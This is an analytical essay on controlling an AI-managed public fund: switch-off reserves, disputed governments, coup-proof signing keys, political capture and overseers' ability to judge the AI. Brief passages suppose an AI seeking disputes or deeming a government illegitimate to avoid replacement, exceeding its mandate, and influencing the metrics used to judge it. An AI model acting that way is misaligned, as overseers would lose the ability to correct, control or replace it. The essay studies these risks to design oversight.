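Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, found no such loss in Norway. They followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period of using AI. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 percent of examinations before and 27.2 percent afterwards, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The seven less experienced doctors did better with the AI but showed no clear gain or loss after it was removed, though some did few examinations in the last phase.

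The Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when the researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may therefore be temporary. Even a temporary loss could hurt a fund, because people would perform worst just after taking over. But AI may help beginners learn. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, studied six doctors and found that those who had trained with AI did better in later examinations.

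In all these studies, doctors kept doing the examinations themselves while the AI pointed out suspicious spots. Airline pilots are a closer comparison, because automation does much of their job. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested 16 Boeing 747 pilots in a simulator. The pilots could still steer and read their instruments fairly well by hand, although only two of them practised at least sometimes with all the main aids off. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding what to do next and recognising failed instruments. With the autopilot on, they spent 20 percent of the time thinking about something unrelated to the flight, compared with 7 percent when flying without the aids.

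Steering may suffer too. *Flying the Needles* (2016), a study of 126 airline pilots, found that the precision of a manual landing approach varied with practice and training. But managing a fund requires judgement and a grasp of the whole situation, which makes it most like the skills that Casner and colleagues found weakest. They cite a 1971 study in which such skills had deteriorated significantly after four months without flying. Casner later told Inside Science that "the more capable the automation gets, the worse the problem gets".

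### When switching off looks too dangerous

*On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations* (Danielsson and Uthemann, 2023) argues that financial authorities could lose the ability to switch off their own AI. The AI does well at simple tasks, so people trust it with harder ones. At first it only gives advice, but officials who can't follow its reasoning may have to accept what it recommends. Eventually the AI performs vital functions that nobody else can, and switching it off seems to risk disaster. *AI and financial stability* (Danielsson, 2025) adds that AI systems at many institutions will interact, so shutting them down might cause more disruption than leaving them on.

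A capable AI earns people's trust, and they can't check thousands of its decisions as it makes them. But its good record may be misleading. Danielsson and Uthemann cite data showing that a typical rich country has a systemic financial crisis in one year out of 43, so an AI could perform well for decades without facing one.

If nobody else can do the AI's work, the authorities are mostly responsible. They choose whether to keep trained staff and separate records, and whether to give the AI a new task before anyone has a plan for taking it back. For plants that can fail within seconds, Bainbridge concluded that nobody should build the plant if no reliable automatic response exists and the consequences of failure are unacceptable. A legislature could similarly refuse to give an AI any function that the fund couldn't carry on without the AI.

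The argument also treats two meanings of "irreplaceable" as one. If people can run the fund but get lower returns than the AI, switching the AI off reduces returns. If they can't run it at all, switching the AI off may leave households without their payouts. A fund that owns listed shares can avoid the second problem fairly easily, but an economy-wide fund may not, especially if the AI has redesigned factories in ways that no engineer understands.

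### What a fund needs in reserve

| Part of the reserve | What it lets people do | A test with the AI switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral default portfolio | Stay invested without choosing companies | List the trades needed to reach it |
| Records readable without the AI | See what the fund owns and owes | Find every payment due in the next 90 days |
| Independent custody and payment systems | Confirm the holdings and pay households | Make one real monthly payout |
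| A second model from another developer | Examine more assets than the staff could alone | Value a sample of loans that an auditor has also valued |
| Trained staff | Make the decisions that no rule covers | Handle an invented crisis with a hidden fault |

The default portfolio matters most, because it allows a small team to run most of the fund. For Norway, it could be the existing benchmark, with each company weighted by its market value. The law would also have to specify when to restore the benchmark's mix of shares and bonds, and what to do with buildings and private loans. The simplest rule for these is to keep them, collect the income and make no new commitments.

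Switching to the default portfolio costs less if the AI's portfolio is already close to it. Suppose buying or selling costs 0.5 percent of the amount traded. If 40 percent of a $1 trillion fund differs from the default, the team has to sell $400 billion of assets and buy $400 billion of others, which costs $4 billion. If only 10 percent differs, the cost is $1 billion. Norway already limits how far its fund's manager can stray from the benchmark, and a similar limit on an AI manager would make the AI easier to remove.

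The default portfolio needs the same legal protection as the mandate. If a minister could add the failing shipbuilder to it, stopping the AI would be enough to make the fund buy the shipbuilder's shares.

People can check the AI's records against those of an independent custodian, a bank that holds the fund's securities and keeps its own list of them. Norway's fund already uses a custodian. Loans and building contracts are harder to check because their terms may be scattered across thousands of documents. The fund could keep a plain summary of each contract and have an auditor compare a sample of the summaries with the originals.

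Staff need regular practice as well as occasional drills. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short time in each shift. A fund could have people permanently manage 2 percent of its money, including some loans and property, so they make real decisions and see the results. They could also practise on past crises. They can't rehearse faults that nobody has thought of, so training should teach general ways of finding and containing problems.

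In a drill, the board should switch the AI off rather than just discuss doing so, since a discussion won't reveal a missing password. Under the rules that Casner and colleagues describe, pilots may not fly on instruments after six months of inactivity, so two drills a year seems a reasonable minimum. If the AI earns half a percentage point a year more than the default, a week without it costs a $1 trillion fund about $100 million. The drill should also cut off any AI tools the staff use daily. Otherwise the staff might find out in a real emergency that they can't read their own contracts without the same developer's model.

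### Exit plans in finance

The European Union already requires something similar of financial firms. Under its Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), a firm that relies on an outside technology provider for an important function must have a documented and tested plan for leaving that provider without disrupting its business. The plan must show how to move the service to another provider or bring it in-house. Before signing, the firm must consider whether the provider would be hard to replace. The contract must guarantee the return of the firm's data in an easily accessible format, and it must let the firm leave if the arrangement prevents regulators from supervising the firm effectively.

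DORA also requires a transition period in which the old provider continues the service. That works if the provider is too expensive or going out of business, but a fund that has caught its AI hiding losses can't let it trade for another six months. The contract could instead require the developer to keep a copy of the AI available to answer questions, with no access to the fund's accounts. These exit rules cover outside providers, so a fund that built its own AI would need a separate rule.

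Large banks must also have resolution plans, often called living wills, which describe how the authorities could deal with a failing bank while services such as payments continue. These plans are closer to what an economy-wide fund would need, because they aim to protect the public as well as the firm's customers. But governments don't always use them. In 2023 the Swiss authorities used emergency law to arrange Credit Suisse's sale to UBS instead of following the bank's resolution plan. A fund's plan should therefore offer several workable options, so that ministers have less reason to improvise.

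### What the reserve would cost

Norway's fund gives a rough idea of the cost. Norges Bank Investment Management spent 7.5 billion kroner in 2025, or 0.038 percent of the fund. Fees to outside managers made up 39 percent of this. The rest, which covered salaries, systems and everything else, came to about 6.7 million kroner per employee.

| Reserve | Yearly cost, in billions of kroner | Extra yearly return that would pay for it, in percentage points |
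|---|---|---|
| A team of 100 | 0.7 | 0.003 |
| The part of NBIM that keeps the fund broadly invested in its benchmark | 2.6 | 0.013 |
| All of NBIM | 7.5 | 0.038 |

NBIM's own managers have beaten the benchmark by an average of 0.24 percentage points a year since 1998, before costs. If an AI couldn't improve on them by even 0.04 points, there would be little reason to use it. Norway also pays for NBIM already, so keeping all of it in reserve would add only the cost of the AI.

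The smaller benchmark team is probably the better choice, though. Keeping all of NBIM would cost about 98 billion kroner more over 20 years. If people had to run the fund for one of those years and beat the benchmark by the usual 0.24 percentage points, they would earn only about 51 billion kroner extra.

These figures apply to a huge fund that owns mostly listed shares. A team of 100 would cost a fund of 200 billion kroner about 0.3 percent a year, so small funds might have to share a team or pay an outside index manager to stand by. Unlisted assets also need more work. NBIM spends 0.083 percent of the value of its unlisted property on managing it, over four times the rate for its benchmark holdings. An economy-wide fund would have to pay even more, because its reserve staff would need to know how to run the businesses it owns, such as power stations.

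### A second AI with the same faults

Danielsson and Uthemann advise authorities to use models from several developers, but warn that a few companies may come to dominate the market and that their users will share blind spots. A second model that learned from similar data, or from the first model's outputs, might make the same error in valuing the bad loans.

The fund can measure how often the two models make the same mistakes by planting known faults. Suppose an auditor alters 200 loan files and each model misses 20. If their mistakes were unrelated, about two files would be missed by both. If both miss the same 12, the second model is a poor check on the first. Giving the second model a separate source of data might help, as the bank supervisor's access to the borrowers' accounts did.

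A second AI model with the same blind spots as the first is still useful if the first model's developer goes bankrupt or discovers a security flaw, because the fund then needs a working replacement more than a second opinion. When the two models give different answers, people still have to decide which answer to accept, so the second model can't replace the trained staff.

### A team that wants its job back

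Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where operators switched to manual control at night unless managers were present. Watching a computer gave them neither the status nor the interest of their earlier skilled work. A fund's reserve team might similarly exaggerate the AI's faults or leak them to the press in the hope of taking over.

That motive is partly useful, because people who want the AI to fail will look hard for its mistakes. But the team shouldn't be able to order a stop, and an auditor should check the team's evidence before the board acts, unless waiting would be dangerous. The team members' pay shouldn't rise when they take over, and their control could end after six months unless the legislature extends it. The 2 percent of the fund they manage needs the same risk limits as the rest, or they might gamble with it to outperform the AI.

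The opposite problem is more likely after ten quiet years, when a finance minister looking for savings may want to cut a team of several hundred people preparing for something that has never happened. The fund law could protect the team by setting its minimum budget as a share of the fund, and by suspending the AI's authority to make new investments if the fund misses a drill or fails the same one twice.

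## Control of a fund when the government is disputed

A reserve team can take over a fund only when somebody with authority tells it to, but sometimes two governments each appoint a board, and both boards send orders to the same bank. When control of public money was disputed in Libya, Venezuela and Afghanistan, foreign banks, courts and governments decided who could use the assets each country held abroad, and for years at a time nobody could.

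### Libya's rival chairmen

The Libyan Investment Authority is a sovereign wealth fund of about $65 billion. The UN Security Council froze its foreign assets in 2011, during the uprising against Muammar Gaddafi, to keep the money from his government. The freeze outlasted Gaddafi, and rival authorities then claimed to govern Libya. Four people told the English courts that they were the fund's chairman or might become chairman through lawsuits in Libya, according to SWFI's *Ali Mahmoud Hassan Mohamed Wins English Court Battle for Chairman Recognition* (2020).

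According to Macfarlanes (2020), the law firm that represented the eventual winner, English courts placed some of the fund's British assets under neutral caretakers, called receivers, from 2015. The judges then had to decide which body was Libya's government and whom it had validly appointed to run the fund.

In 2019 the High Court declared that the Government of National Accord had represented Libya since April 2017, and that English law settled the question whenever it arose in an English court (Maitland Chambers' *Ali Mahmoud Hassan Mohamed v (1) Abdulmagid Breish* (2019)). In March 2020 it declared Ali Mahmoud Hassan Mohamed the fund's validly appointed chairman. The Court of Appeal agreed with the 2019 decision in May 2020. Blackstone Chambers explains that, because the British government recognised the Government of National Accord, the other claimants could not argue that it was unlawful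 under Libyan law.

The ruling came five years after the first receivership and applied only under English law. It also left the UN freeze in place. In January 2025 the Security Council let the fund move idle cash into low-risk deposits and bonds, but the money and the interest had to stay frozen.

### One voice on Venezuela's gold

Venezuela's central bank keeps about 31 tonnes of gold at the Bank of England. In February 2019 the British government recognised Juan Guaidó, the head of Venezuela's National Assembly, as interim president, because it considered Nicolás Maduro's re-election deeply flawed. Guaidó appointed a board to control the central bank's foreign assets. Maduro's board still ran the bank in Caracas, and both boards claimed the gold.

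Deutsche Bank, which owed the Venezuelan central bank about $120 million, also received conflicting instructions. Both banks went to court instead of choosing a side. Deutsche Bank asked an English court to appoint receivers and paid them the money, and the Bank of England asked a court to decide whose instructions it should follow.

The case reached the UK Supreme Court as *"Maduro Board" of the Central Bank of Venezuela v "Guaidó Board"* (2021). The judges applied the "one voice" rule, under which British courts accept as conclusive the British government's statement about who is a foreign head of state. The rule has roots in an 1804 case that arose from the Swiss Revolution and also involved the Bank of England.

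The Court of Appeal wanted to ask the Foreign Office whether it still accepted Maduro as the person actually in power, even if Guaidó was the rightful president. The question was reasonable, since Britain had kept its ambassador in Caracas and denied diplomatic status to Guaidó's representative. The Supreme Court ruled that the inquiry was unnecessary because Britain had clearly recognised Guaidó, so for English courts Maduro was not president for any purpose.

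English courts also generally don't question what a foreign government does on its own territory, so they would treat Guaidó's appointments as valid. The remaining obstacle was that Venezuela's highest court had annulled Guaidó's board a week after he created it. The UK Supreme Court sent that issue back to a lower court. In June 2023 the Court of Appeal held that the one voice rule barred British courts from recognising the Venezuelan judgments (Claypoole, Devendra and Taylor, 2023, *What Venezuelan Gold Fight Means For UK One Voice Doctrine*).

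Guaidó's board did not get the gold, even though a High Court judge ruled for it in 2022. The judge left access to the reserves for another hearing, EFE reported, and that October the court denied the board relief, according to Fountain Court Chambers (2022).

So the case depended on a British minister's statement, and recognition is a political tool. Britain stopped formally recognising governments in 1980, partly because people mistook recognition for approval, but it made an exception for Guaidó. In January 2026, two days after US forces captured Maduro, Foreign Secretary Yvette Cooper told parliament that Britain still did not recognise the regime, because "it is important that we have the pressure in place" for a move to democracy (Parallel Parliament's *Monday 5th January 2026* (2026)).

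### The gold in 2026

After Maduro's capture, Venezuela's highest court, which is loyal to the ruling party, ordered Delcy Rodríguez to take over as acting president. Yapur and Itriago report in *Delcy Rodríguez recognized as 'sole' Venezuela leader by US in court* that in March the United States, which had once backed Guaidó, told a federal court in New York that it recognised Rodríguez as "sole Head of State". Britain had refused that recognition in January, so Rodríguez could have authority over Venezuelan property in New York but not over the gold in London.

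Two earthquakes struck Venezuela in June. Within days, members of the British parliament proposed a motion, *Release of Venezuela's gold reserves held at the Bank of England* (2026), which cited reports of over 1,000 deaths. In August, Rodríguez's government and the opposition agreed to recover the gold together and spend it on rebuilding, with international auditors and payments through US Treasury accounts, according to IntelliNews' *Venezuela's Bank of England gold to be routed through US Treasury accounts* (2026).

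Even this agreement didn't release the gold. The Bank of England said in September that it could not act until a court ruled on who controlled the account, and that the two sides would have to request the ruling, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Venezuela seeks to transfer disputed UK gold reserves to New York*. *Venezuela demands to the Bank of England the return of gold reserves* (De La Cruz, 2026) reports that Rodríguez was still demanding the gold in late October and told officials to begin proceedings.

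### What a freeze preserves and what it costs

*Venezuela Gold Doubles in Value in London* (Martinez, 2026) reports that the gold was worth about $4 billion by October 2026, twice its value in 2022. The freeze kept Maduro from spending it, and the price happened to rise. By contrast, frozen cash that earned nothing would lose about a quarter of its purchasing power to 2 percent annual inflation over 14 years, roughly the time between the start of Libya's freeze and the change of 2025.

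Venezuelans also couldn't use the gold when they badly needed it. Consumer prices were rising by 20 percent a month in August, according to Reuters' *Venezuela looks to UK-held gold reserves for reconstruction as inflation surges* (2026).

The United States tried to work around this problem in Afghanistan. When the Taliban took Kabul in August 2021, the US government froze about $7 billion that the Afghan central bank held in New York. In September 2022 it moved half of the money to a new foundation in Switzerland, the Fund for the Afghan People, so that it could help Afghans without passing through the Taliban. The foundation's four trustees are two Afghan economists, an American official and a Swiss official, and all four must agree to any payment. By the end of 2024 the fund had earned interest, but the trustees had spent none of the money on Afghans.

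A foreign caretaker also needs supervision. IntelliNews reported that the US Treasury has managed Venezuela's oil revenue since Maduro's capture and pays it out at Washington's discretion. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Where Has All the Money Gone?* reports that the Treasury had authorised about $3 billion in payments, but that an official who testified to Congress did not know how much was left.

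### A coup with the right keys

An AI manager could face the same problem without a foreign court to turn to. Suppose a $1 trillion fund pays households $30 billion a year. Soldiers seize the finance ministry and the device that signs its orders, and dissolve the supreme court. They then send the AI a correctly signed order to sell $20 billion of shares and pay the army. The finance minister, who has escaped abroad, sends the AI an unsigned message asking it to refuse.

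| Rule for accepting an order | What happens to the army's order | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The ministry's key is enough | The AI pays the army | Whoever steals the key controls the fund |
| A named court must confirm who the minister is | The AI waits | The army can appoint a new court with the old name |
| Five of seven independent keyholders must sign | The AI waits, unless the army gets four more keys | Three keyholders can block every order |
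| The AI judges who is legitimate | The AI refuses if it thinks this is a coup | The AI decides who governs |
| The AI freezes the fund and pays households a fixed amount | The AI sells nothing for the army, and households keep their income | Anyone who can create a dispute can freeze the fund |

An AI that followed the key would be working as designed. It would accept correction from whoever held the key, because a digital signature shows which key signed an order but not whether the person who used the key was entitled to use it. A compulsory delay on large payments would help by giving other officials time to cancel a stolen key.

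Venezuela shows the trouble with relying on a named court. Maduro's opponents accused its highest court of acting corruptly to keep him in power, and the same court installed Rodríguez after Maduro's capture. An AI that followed this court would have obeyed Maduro's board throughout. The law could instead name the judges in office on a certain date, but they would eventually retire, and the AI would then have to decide whether their successors were legitimate.

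### How many keys

Several keyholders are harder to capture than one, but they can also deadlock. With seven keys and a threshold of five, plotters need five keys to control the fund and three to block it. If the threshold is four, they need four for either. With n keys and a threshold of k, it takes k keys to control the fund and n − k + 1 to block it, so a higher threshold makes the fund harder to control but easier to block. The Afghan foundation is at one extreme because a thief would need all four trustees, and any one trustee can stop a payment.

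Seven keys also give little protection if five of the keyholders work in the same capital, where soldiers can arrest them all in one night. If the country placed the other two abroad and required six signatures, the army could not command the fund. But the two foreign keyholders could together block a lawful government too, and might use that power to pressure it, as Britain has used recognition.

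The keys also have to pass to new holders after an ordinary election. If the old keyholders must approve the new ones, a defeated government can lock out the winner. If an election commission hands over the keys, the army has a reason to capture the commission. Under every such rule, the AI has to take somebody's authority for granted. In the English cases, the British government had that authority.

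### An AI that judges legitimacy

A capable AI could read the constitution, follow the news and decide whether there had been a coup. It would probably recognise an obvious one, such as soldiers occupying the finance ministry. Venezuela in 2019 was a harder case, because the National Assembly and the highest court each cited the constitution against the other, and English judges ended up relying on the UK government's decision about whom to recognise as president.

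Even an AI that was good at recognizing coups would often be wrong when it refused an order, because most changes of government are lawful. Suppose a country has 20 lawful changes for every coup, and the AI misjudges 5 percent of each. For every 21 changes, it would refuse an average of one lawful government and 0.95 coup governments, so about half of its refusals would be wrong.

Rivals would try to influence the AI's judgement with false reports, and so might the company that built it. A faulty AI might also decide that a government planning to replace it was illegitimate. Any keyholder should therefore be able to stop the AI's trading, whatever the AI thinks of the people in power. The army could use that power too, but stopping trades wouldn't give it the $20 billion.

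### Freezing the fund and paying households

A freeze with fixed payments avoids most of this. The AI doesn't have to choose a government, the army gets no new money from the fund, and households don't lose their income as they would under a total freeze. But it isn't neutral, because it hurts whichever side needs the fund's money to govern, which was the point of Britain's pressure on Venezuela. The payments also help the new rulers a little, because the rulers can tax them and people with an income are less likely to revolt.

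The law would have to define the payment and who receives it. At Venezuela's inflation rate of 20 percent a month, an amount fixed in local money would buy only about 11 percent as much after a year. Adjusting it for inflation would prevent this, but the new rulers might control the statistics office, so the price data would have to come from another source. The AI should also use the list of recipients from before the dispute, because the army could add invented names to a later one. Somebody independent would have to record births and deaths to keep the list current.

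The greatest weakness of freezing the fund during a dispute is that disputes are easy to create. If naming a rival finance minister were enough to trigger a freeze, the loser of any election could do it. An outgoing government could do the same to stop its successor from changing the mandate, and a foreign government could do it by recognising somebody else. An AI that wanted to keep its job might also look for disputes, since a freeze could prevent its replacement.

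The trigger for a freeze should therefore be a fact that needs little interpretation, such as three of the seven keyholders signing a formal objection. A freeze caused by a false alarm should be easy to end. If the court still exists, it could have 30 days to confirm or reject the objection. If it has been dissolved, the freeze could continue until five of the original keyholders agree to end it.

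The AI could also carry out any order that both rival governments sign, because it wouldn't have to decide between them. This rule could have released Venezuela's gold once the two sides asked for it together. But rivals can agree to split the money between themselves, so an auditor should still check where it goes.

### Assets at home

Venezuela's gold was safe from Maduro because it was in London. An economy-wide fund would own mostly domestic factories, power stations and data centres, which soldiers can seize without the AI's permission. They could order a plant's managers to hand over its revenue, alter the register of owners and install another AI. The original AI could refuse to sign their orders, but its refusal wouldn't physically stop them.

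A long freeze would also do more damage there. Gold can sit in a vault for seven years, but at a replacement rate of 5 percent a year, about 35 percent of the machines and buildings would wear out in that time. The AI would have to keep replacing them during the freeze, and the army could then threaten managers to win the contracts.

The fund could keep a reserve abroad in case control of the government is disputed. At a payout of 3 percent a year, two years of payments would take 6 percent of the fund. But foreign courts could also freeze the reserve, and would probably follow their own governments on who may use it. The fund would need an advance agreement that payments to households continue during a dispute, and the foreign bank holding the reserve would need a way to pay those households without going through the new rulers. Copies of the ownership records in several countries would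 help a later government prove what the fund had owned.

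## Political capture and unaccountable power

Even when nobody disputes who governs, an AI-run fund can raise two opposite fears. Ministers who can overrule the manager may use that power for favours, but a manager they can't overrule may gain economic power without being accountable to anyone. Two scandals at public funds offer evidence on the first fear. Evidence on the second is thinner and comes mostly from comparing an AI manager with other unelected bodies.

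### Malaysia's approval clause

1Malaysia Development Berhad (1MDB) was an investment company owned by Malaysia's finance ministry. It began in 2009 as a fund for the oil-producing state of Terengganu, and the federal government took it over that July. Malaysia's parliamentary accounts committee (Jawatankuasa Kira-Kira Wang Negara) investigated it in *Kawalan Pengurusan Tadbir Urus 1Malaysia Development Berhad (1MDB)* (2016). Article 117 of the company's founding documents required the prime minister's written approval to change those documents or to appoint or dismiss directors and senior managers. The same approval was required for financial commitments, including investments, that involved matters such as a federal guarantee or the national interest. The federal government made the final decision on what counted as the national interest.

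The clause may have started as a safeguard. Malaysiakini's *Ex-CEO* reports that Shahrol Halmi, the company's first chief executive, said it was there to protect the government, which had guaranteed a 5 billion ringgit bond. But in May 2009 the board ordered a halt to that bond, and three days later Shahrol signed an agreement to go ahead. His excuse to the committee was that he had ignored the board because Article 117 gave the real power to the shareholder. The committee received no document showing that the clause existed at the time.

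That September, 1MDB agreed to put $1 billion into a joint venture with a private oil company, PetroSaudi. The proposal had reached the prime minister, Najib Razak, in letters dated 28 August. 1MDB's board first heard of it on 18 September, and 1MDB signed ten days later. The board had asked for three seats on the venture's board, but the contract gave 1MDB two. Managers sent only $300 million to the venture. The other $700 million went to a company that had no part in the deal, and 1MDB's board never approved the split.

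Najib did none of this formally. Shahrol testified that nobody had ever invoked Article 117, according to The Star's *PM's approval in 1MDB's MAA Article 117 was never invoked, court told* (2020). The instructions came through Low Taek Jho, a businessman who held no post at 1MDB. In December 2025 a judge found that 1MDB's officers obeyed Low because they believed he spoke for Najib. Malay Mail (2025) reported that Article 117, two other articles, and Najib's positions as prime minister and finance minister had put him at the top of all decision-making. The judge sentenced Najib to 15 years in prison for abuse of power and money laundering, and described Low as Najib's "proxy or agent" in the written judgment, according to Bernama's *Judge* (2026).

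The prime minister's power under Article 117 mattered even though nobody formally used it. It made Low's messages believable and shut out the people who might have objected. The finance ministry was 1MDB's sole shareholder, but its officials testified that they never received a report from the company. The ministry couldn't remove Article 117 either, because changing it also needed the prime minister's approval, as The Edge Markets reported. A fund law should therefore never let the holder of an override decide whether to keep it.

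A later chief executive pointed out that anyone could read the clause in the public company register, according to Malay Mail (2015). Outsiders could see that Najib had the power, but not how he was using his influence.

### The Samsung vote

South Korea's pension fund had more formal protection, but a minister got around it. In July 2015, two Samsung companies, Samsung C&T and Cheil Industries, wanted to merge. The National Pension Service, which owned large stakes in both, had the casting vote. President Park Geun-hye personally told the president's office and the health and welfare ministry to make sure it voted yes, according to Solicitors Journal's *Republic of Korea v Elliott Associates*. She did so partly because a foreign investor, the American fund Elliott, was campaigning against the merger.

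The minister, Moon Hyung-pyo, pressured the fund through ministry officials. Its investment chief, Hong Wan-seon, ordered a report that exaggerated the merger's benefits, and the fund's investment committee voted in favour. Prosecutors put the fund's loss at 138.8 billion won. Heo reported in *‘Samsung Merger Support Pressure’ Moon Hyung-pyo and Hong Wan-seon Sentenced* that in April 2022 the supreme court upheld both men's sentences of two and a half years.

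The merger may have been lawful. Korean courts acquitted Samsung's chairman, Lee Jae-yong, of charges that included stock manipulation, and the last appeal ended in July 2025 (Associated Press, 2025). His acquittal is compatible with Moon's conviction, because Moon's crime was interfering with a vote that the law had left to the fund, which would have been a crime even if the merger had turned out well.

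Hong's method would also work on an AI. Suppose two companies are worth 1,000 each, and a fund owns 10 percent of the first and 5 percent of the second, so its shares are worth 150. The merger terms give the first company's owners only 45 percent of the new company, which leaves the fund with 7.25 percent of it. If merging adds 20 to the companies' combined value, the fund's stake will be worth about 146, so the fund should vote no. But if a false report claims that merging adds 100, the stake will appear to be worth about 152, and an AI that relies on the report would vote yes without anyone overriding it. For large votes, the fund could get a second estimate from an outside valuer and have the AI decide again using it.

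### Secret, specific and free

In both cases, the influence was secret and concerned particular deals, and the person using it faced no consequences at the time. The final ruling against Moon came nearly seven years after the vote, and Najib's conviction over 1MDB came 16 years after the PetroSaudi deal. In a separate civil case about a former 1MDB subsidiary, a judge ordered Najib to pay $1.3 billion and treated the secrecy as evidence of bad faith. The judge said an honest official "has no reason to conceal material facts" from oversight bodies, according to Free Malaysia Today's *High Court orders Najib to pay SRC US$1.3bil* (2026).

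Making an override public deters a minister from misusing it only if someone can punish the misuse. Suppose a minister gains 10 from a favour and would lose 30 if punished for it. If secret pressure has a 10 percent chance of leading to punishment, the expected loss is 3, so the favour is worthwhile to the minister. A published order is also worthwhile unless the chance that voters, legislators or courts will punish it is above one in three.

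President Erdoğan openly controls Türkiye's sovereign fund, and few people are in a position to object. He appointed himself chair of its board. According to Feldstein and Vittori (2025), in *Trump's Sovereign Wealth Fund Brings High Stakes and Serious Risks*, parliament and the public auditors lost their oversight of the assets that the government moved into the fund, and private firms wrote the audits, some of which were secret.

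| Case | Could the public see it at the time? | How narrow was it? | Who could object? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1MDB | Only the clause | Particular deals | The board, which managers bypassed |
| Samsung vote | No | One vote | Nobody outside the fund, until it came out |
| Türkiye's fund | Partly | The whole fund | Few people with access to the accounts |
| New Zealand's 2009 direction | Yes | All domestic investment | The fund's board, parliament and voters |
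| Norway's 2025 pause | Yes | All ethical exclusions | Parliament and voters |

Nobody has shown that the overrides in New Zealand and Norway enriched a politician or an ally. This mildly supports public and general overrides, but both countries also have strong courts and a free press, which would discourage corruption under almost any rule.

A public procedure also doesn't stop ministers from pressing the fund privately. A minister who would lose votes by publishing an order to buy the failing shipbuilder's shares can still telephone the fund. Korea's minister didn't need an override power, so abolishing such powers wouldn't have stopped him. The law has to forbid private instructions as well, for instance by requiring the fund to record every contact with officials about an investment and to ignore any instruction that isn't in a public register.

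This rule would be easier to apply to an AI than to a person. An investment chief can act on a politician's private hint and invent a justification later. An AI receives its instructions as data, which the fund can log and an auditor can check, though the log wouldn't reveal whether the AI had yielded to political pressure without receiving a message.

### Who answers for an independent fund

The Samsung vote led to a further dispute over who was responsible for it. Elliott claimed compensation from South Korea under a trade agreement, and in 2023 a tribunal awarded it about 59 billion won plus interest. The tribunal treated the pension service as part of the state. In February 2026 an English judge set aside part of the award (Foxton 2026, in *Republic of Korea v Elliott Associates, LP*).

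According to *Korea Prevails in Section 67 Challenge at the English Court* (Korean Ministry of Justice, 2026), the judge reasoned that the National Pension Service has its own legal personality, that investing pensions is not a core state function like policing, and that the government doesn't wholly control the service's daily decisions. But the interventions by the president's office and the health ministry did count as acts of the state. The tribunal must now decide whether they caused Elliott's loss.

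The ministry won this case, so its account may be biased, but the principle matters for any insulated fund. If the fund is legally separate, people it has harmed may have to prove that officials pressured it into the decision. With an AI manager, they might prove this by rerunning a saved copy of the AI, as long as the law requires the fund to keep one. If no official pressured the fund, they need someone else to hold responsible for the AI's decision.

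### When overseers can't judge the manager

Democracies already give unelected experts a great deal of power. Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, set out conditions for doing this legitimately in *Unelected Power* (2018). *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) summarises them as requiring an independent agency to have a clear but limited mandate, be transparent, and work within explicit limits on what the legislature has delegated to it.

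Norway's fund fits these conditions fairly well. An economy-wide fund could have a clear mandate, but hardly a limited one. Earning the highest return is a narrow task for an owner of 1.5 percent of each company. An owner of nearly every company, given the same task, would be deciding which towns keep their factories, what electricity costs and which industries the country has, and legislatures usually keep such decisions for themselves.

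Rost argues that even a well-written mandate depends on overseers being able to judge the manager's work, a condition nobody has had to write down. Central banks publish minutes, their governors testify to legislators, and governments can appoint new governors. These checks work because legislators, with help from staff economists, can tell whether inflation is on target and whether a governor's explanation makes sense. A bank that explains itself poorly can still face hard questions in parliament, so one check can fail without the others failing. But if an AI manager is so far ahead of its overseers that they can't judge its work, the checks all fail together, because the overseers can't understand its reports, test its answers or know when to replace it.

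Suppose, for illustration, that three independent checks each miss a serious fault 20 percent of the time. All three then miss it in only 0.8 percent of cases. If there is also a 30 percent chance that the overseers can't judge the manager at all, in which case every check fails, the chance that all three miss the fault rises to about 31 percent. Adding a fourth check of the same kind lowers it by less than half a percentage point. Money spent on improving the overseers' ability to judge the manager would reduce the risk far more.

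The philosopher Philip Pettit defines domination as living under someone who could interfere with you at will, even if they never do. By that standard, an AI manager that always behaved well would still dominate a public that had no real means of contesting its decisions. The usual remedy for a human institution is to reform its rules or replace its leaders. Rost points out that neither would address the problem if it is the gap in ability between the AI and humans.

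Rost also expects a capable AI's powers to grow. Legislators who are pleased with its results may give it more tasks through a series of votes, each sensible on its own. In a crisis, it may exceed its mandate, do well and receive approval afterwards. The limits of any task are also vague, so a fund manager could reasonably argue that it needs a say in energy policy to invest well in power stations.

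This concerns a hypothetical system far more capable than any human institution, not a current model. Rost gives no sharp threshold for when the checks stop working, but a fund could look for one. It could show its overseers pairs of decisions, one sound and one an auditor had deliberately spoiled, and ask them to pick the sound one. If they did no better than chance, the legal right to dismiss the manager would be worth little.

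### Judging by results

Overseers don't have to follow the AI's reasoning if they can judge its results. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz held that an authority is legitimate if people do better, by their own reasons, when they follow it. Rost considers this the most promising defence of AI authority, but cautions that the AI may change the economy so much that nobody can tell what would have happened without it, and that it may learn to influence the figures people use to judge it.

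Both difficulties are small for a fund like Norway's, which has an outside benchmark, and large for an economy-wide fund, which has none. But an economy-wide fund would own thousands of businesses, so the law could require similar ones to be divided at random between two managers and their returns compared. Suppose one manager truly earns 1 percentage point a year more, and returns vary between businesses by about 5 points. With 50 businesses each, the typical error in the comparison is also about 1 point, so one year's results would be weak evidence. With 500 each, the error falls to about 0.3 points, and one year would usually be enough to show which manager was better.

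The experiment can show which manager is better, but not whether both are pursuing something the public doesn't want. If both raised returns by closing every factory in remote towns, neither would look worse. Residents could report that kind of harm without any expertise, so their complaints are a useful check however well or badly the overseers judge investments.

### Help from other AI systems

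Legislators could also use AI to make up for their lack of expertise, as they now use staff economists. This works best where a problem is hard to find but easy to confirm. An AI might search 100,000 loan contracts for signs of false valuation, which would take a human team years. A lawyer can then check a clause it flags in an hour. Legislators then have to trust the AI only to search thoroughly, which an auditor can test by planting contracts with false valuations.

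The overseers' AI helps less with a judgement such as whether to build ten power stations for the electricity demand of 2050. If it disagrees with the manager about that, no single document can settle the question, and legislators may believe whichever system is more persuasive. They will also learn nothing if both systems share a fault. Rost suggests that having several AI systems check each other might avoid a single point of failure, but people would still have to decide which system to believe.

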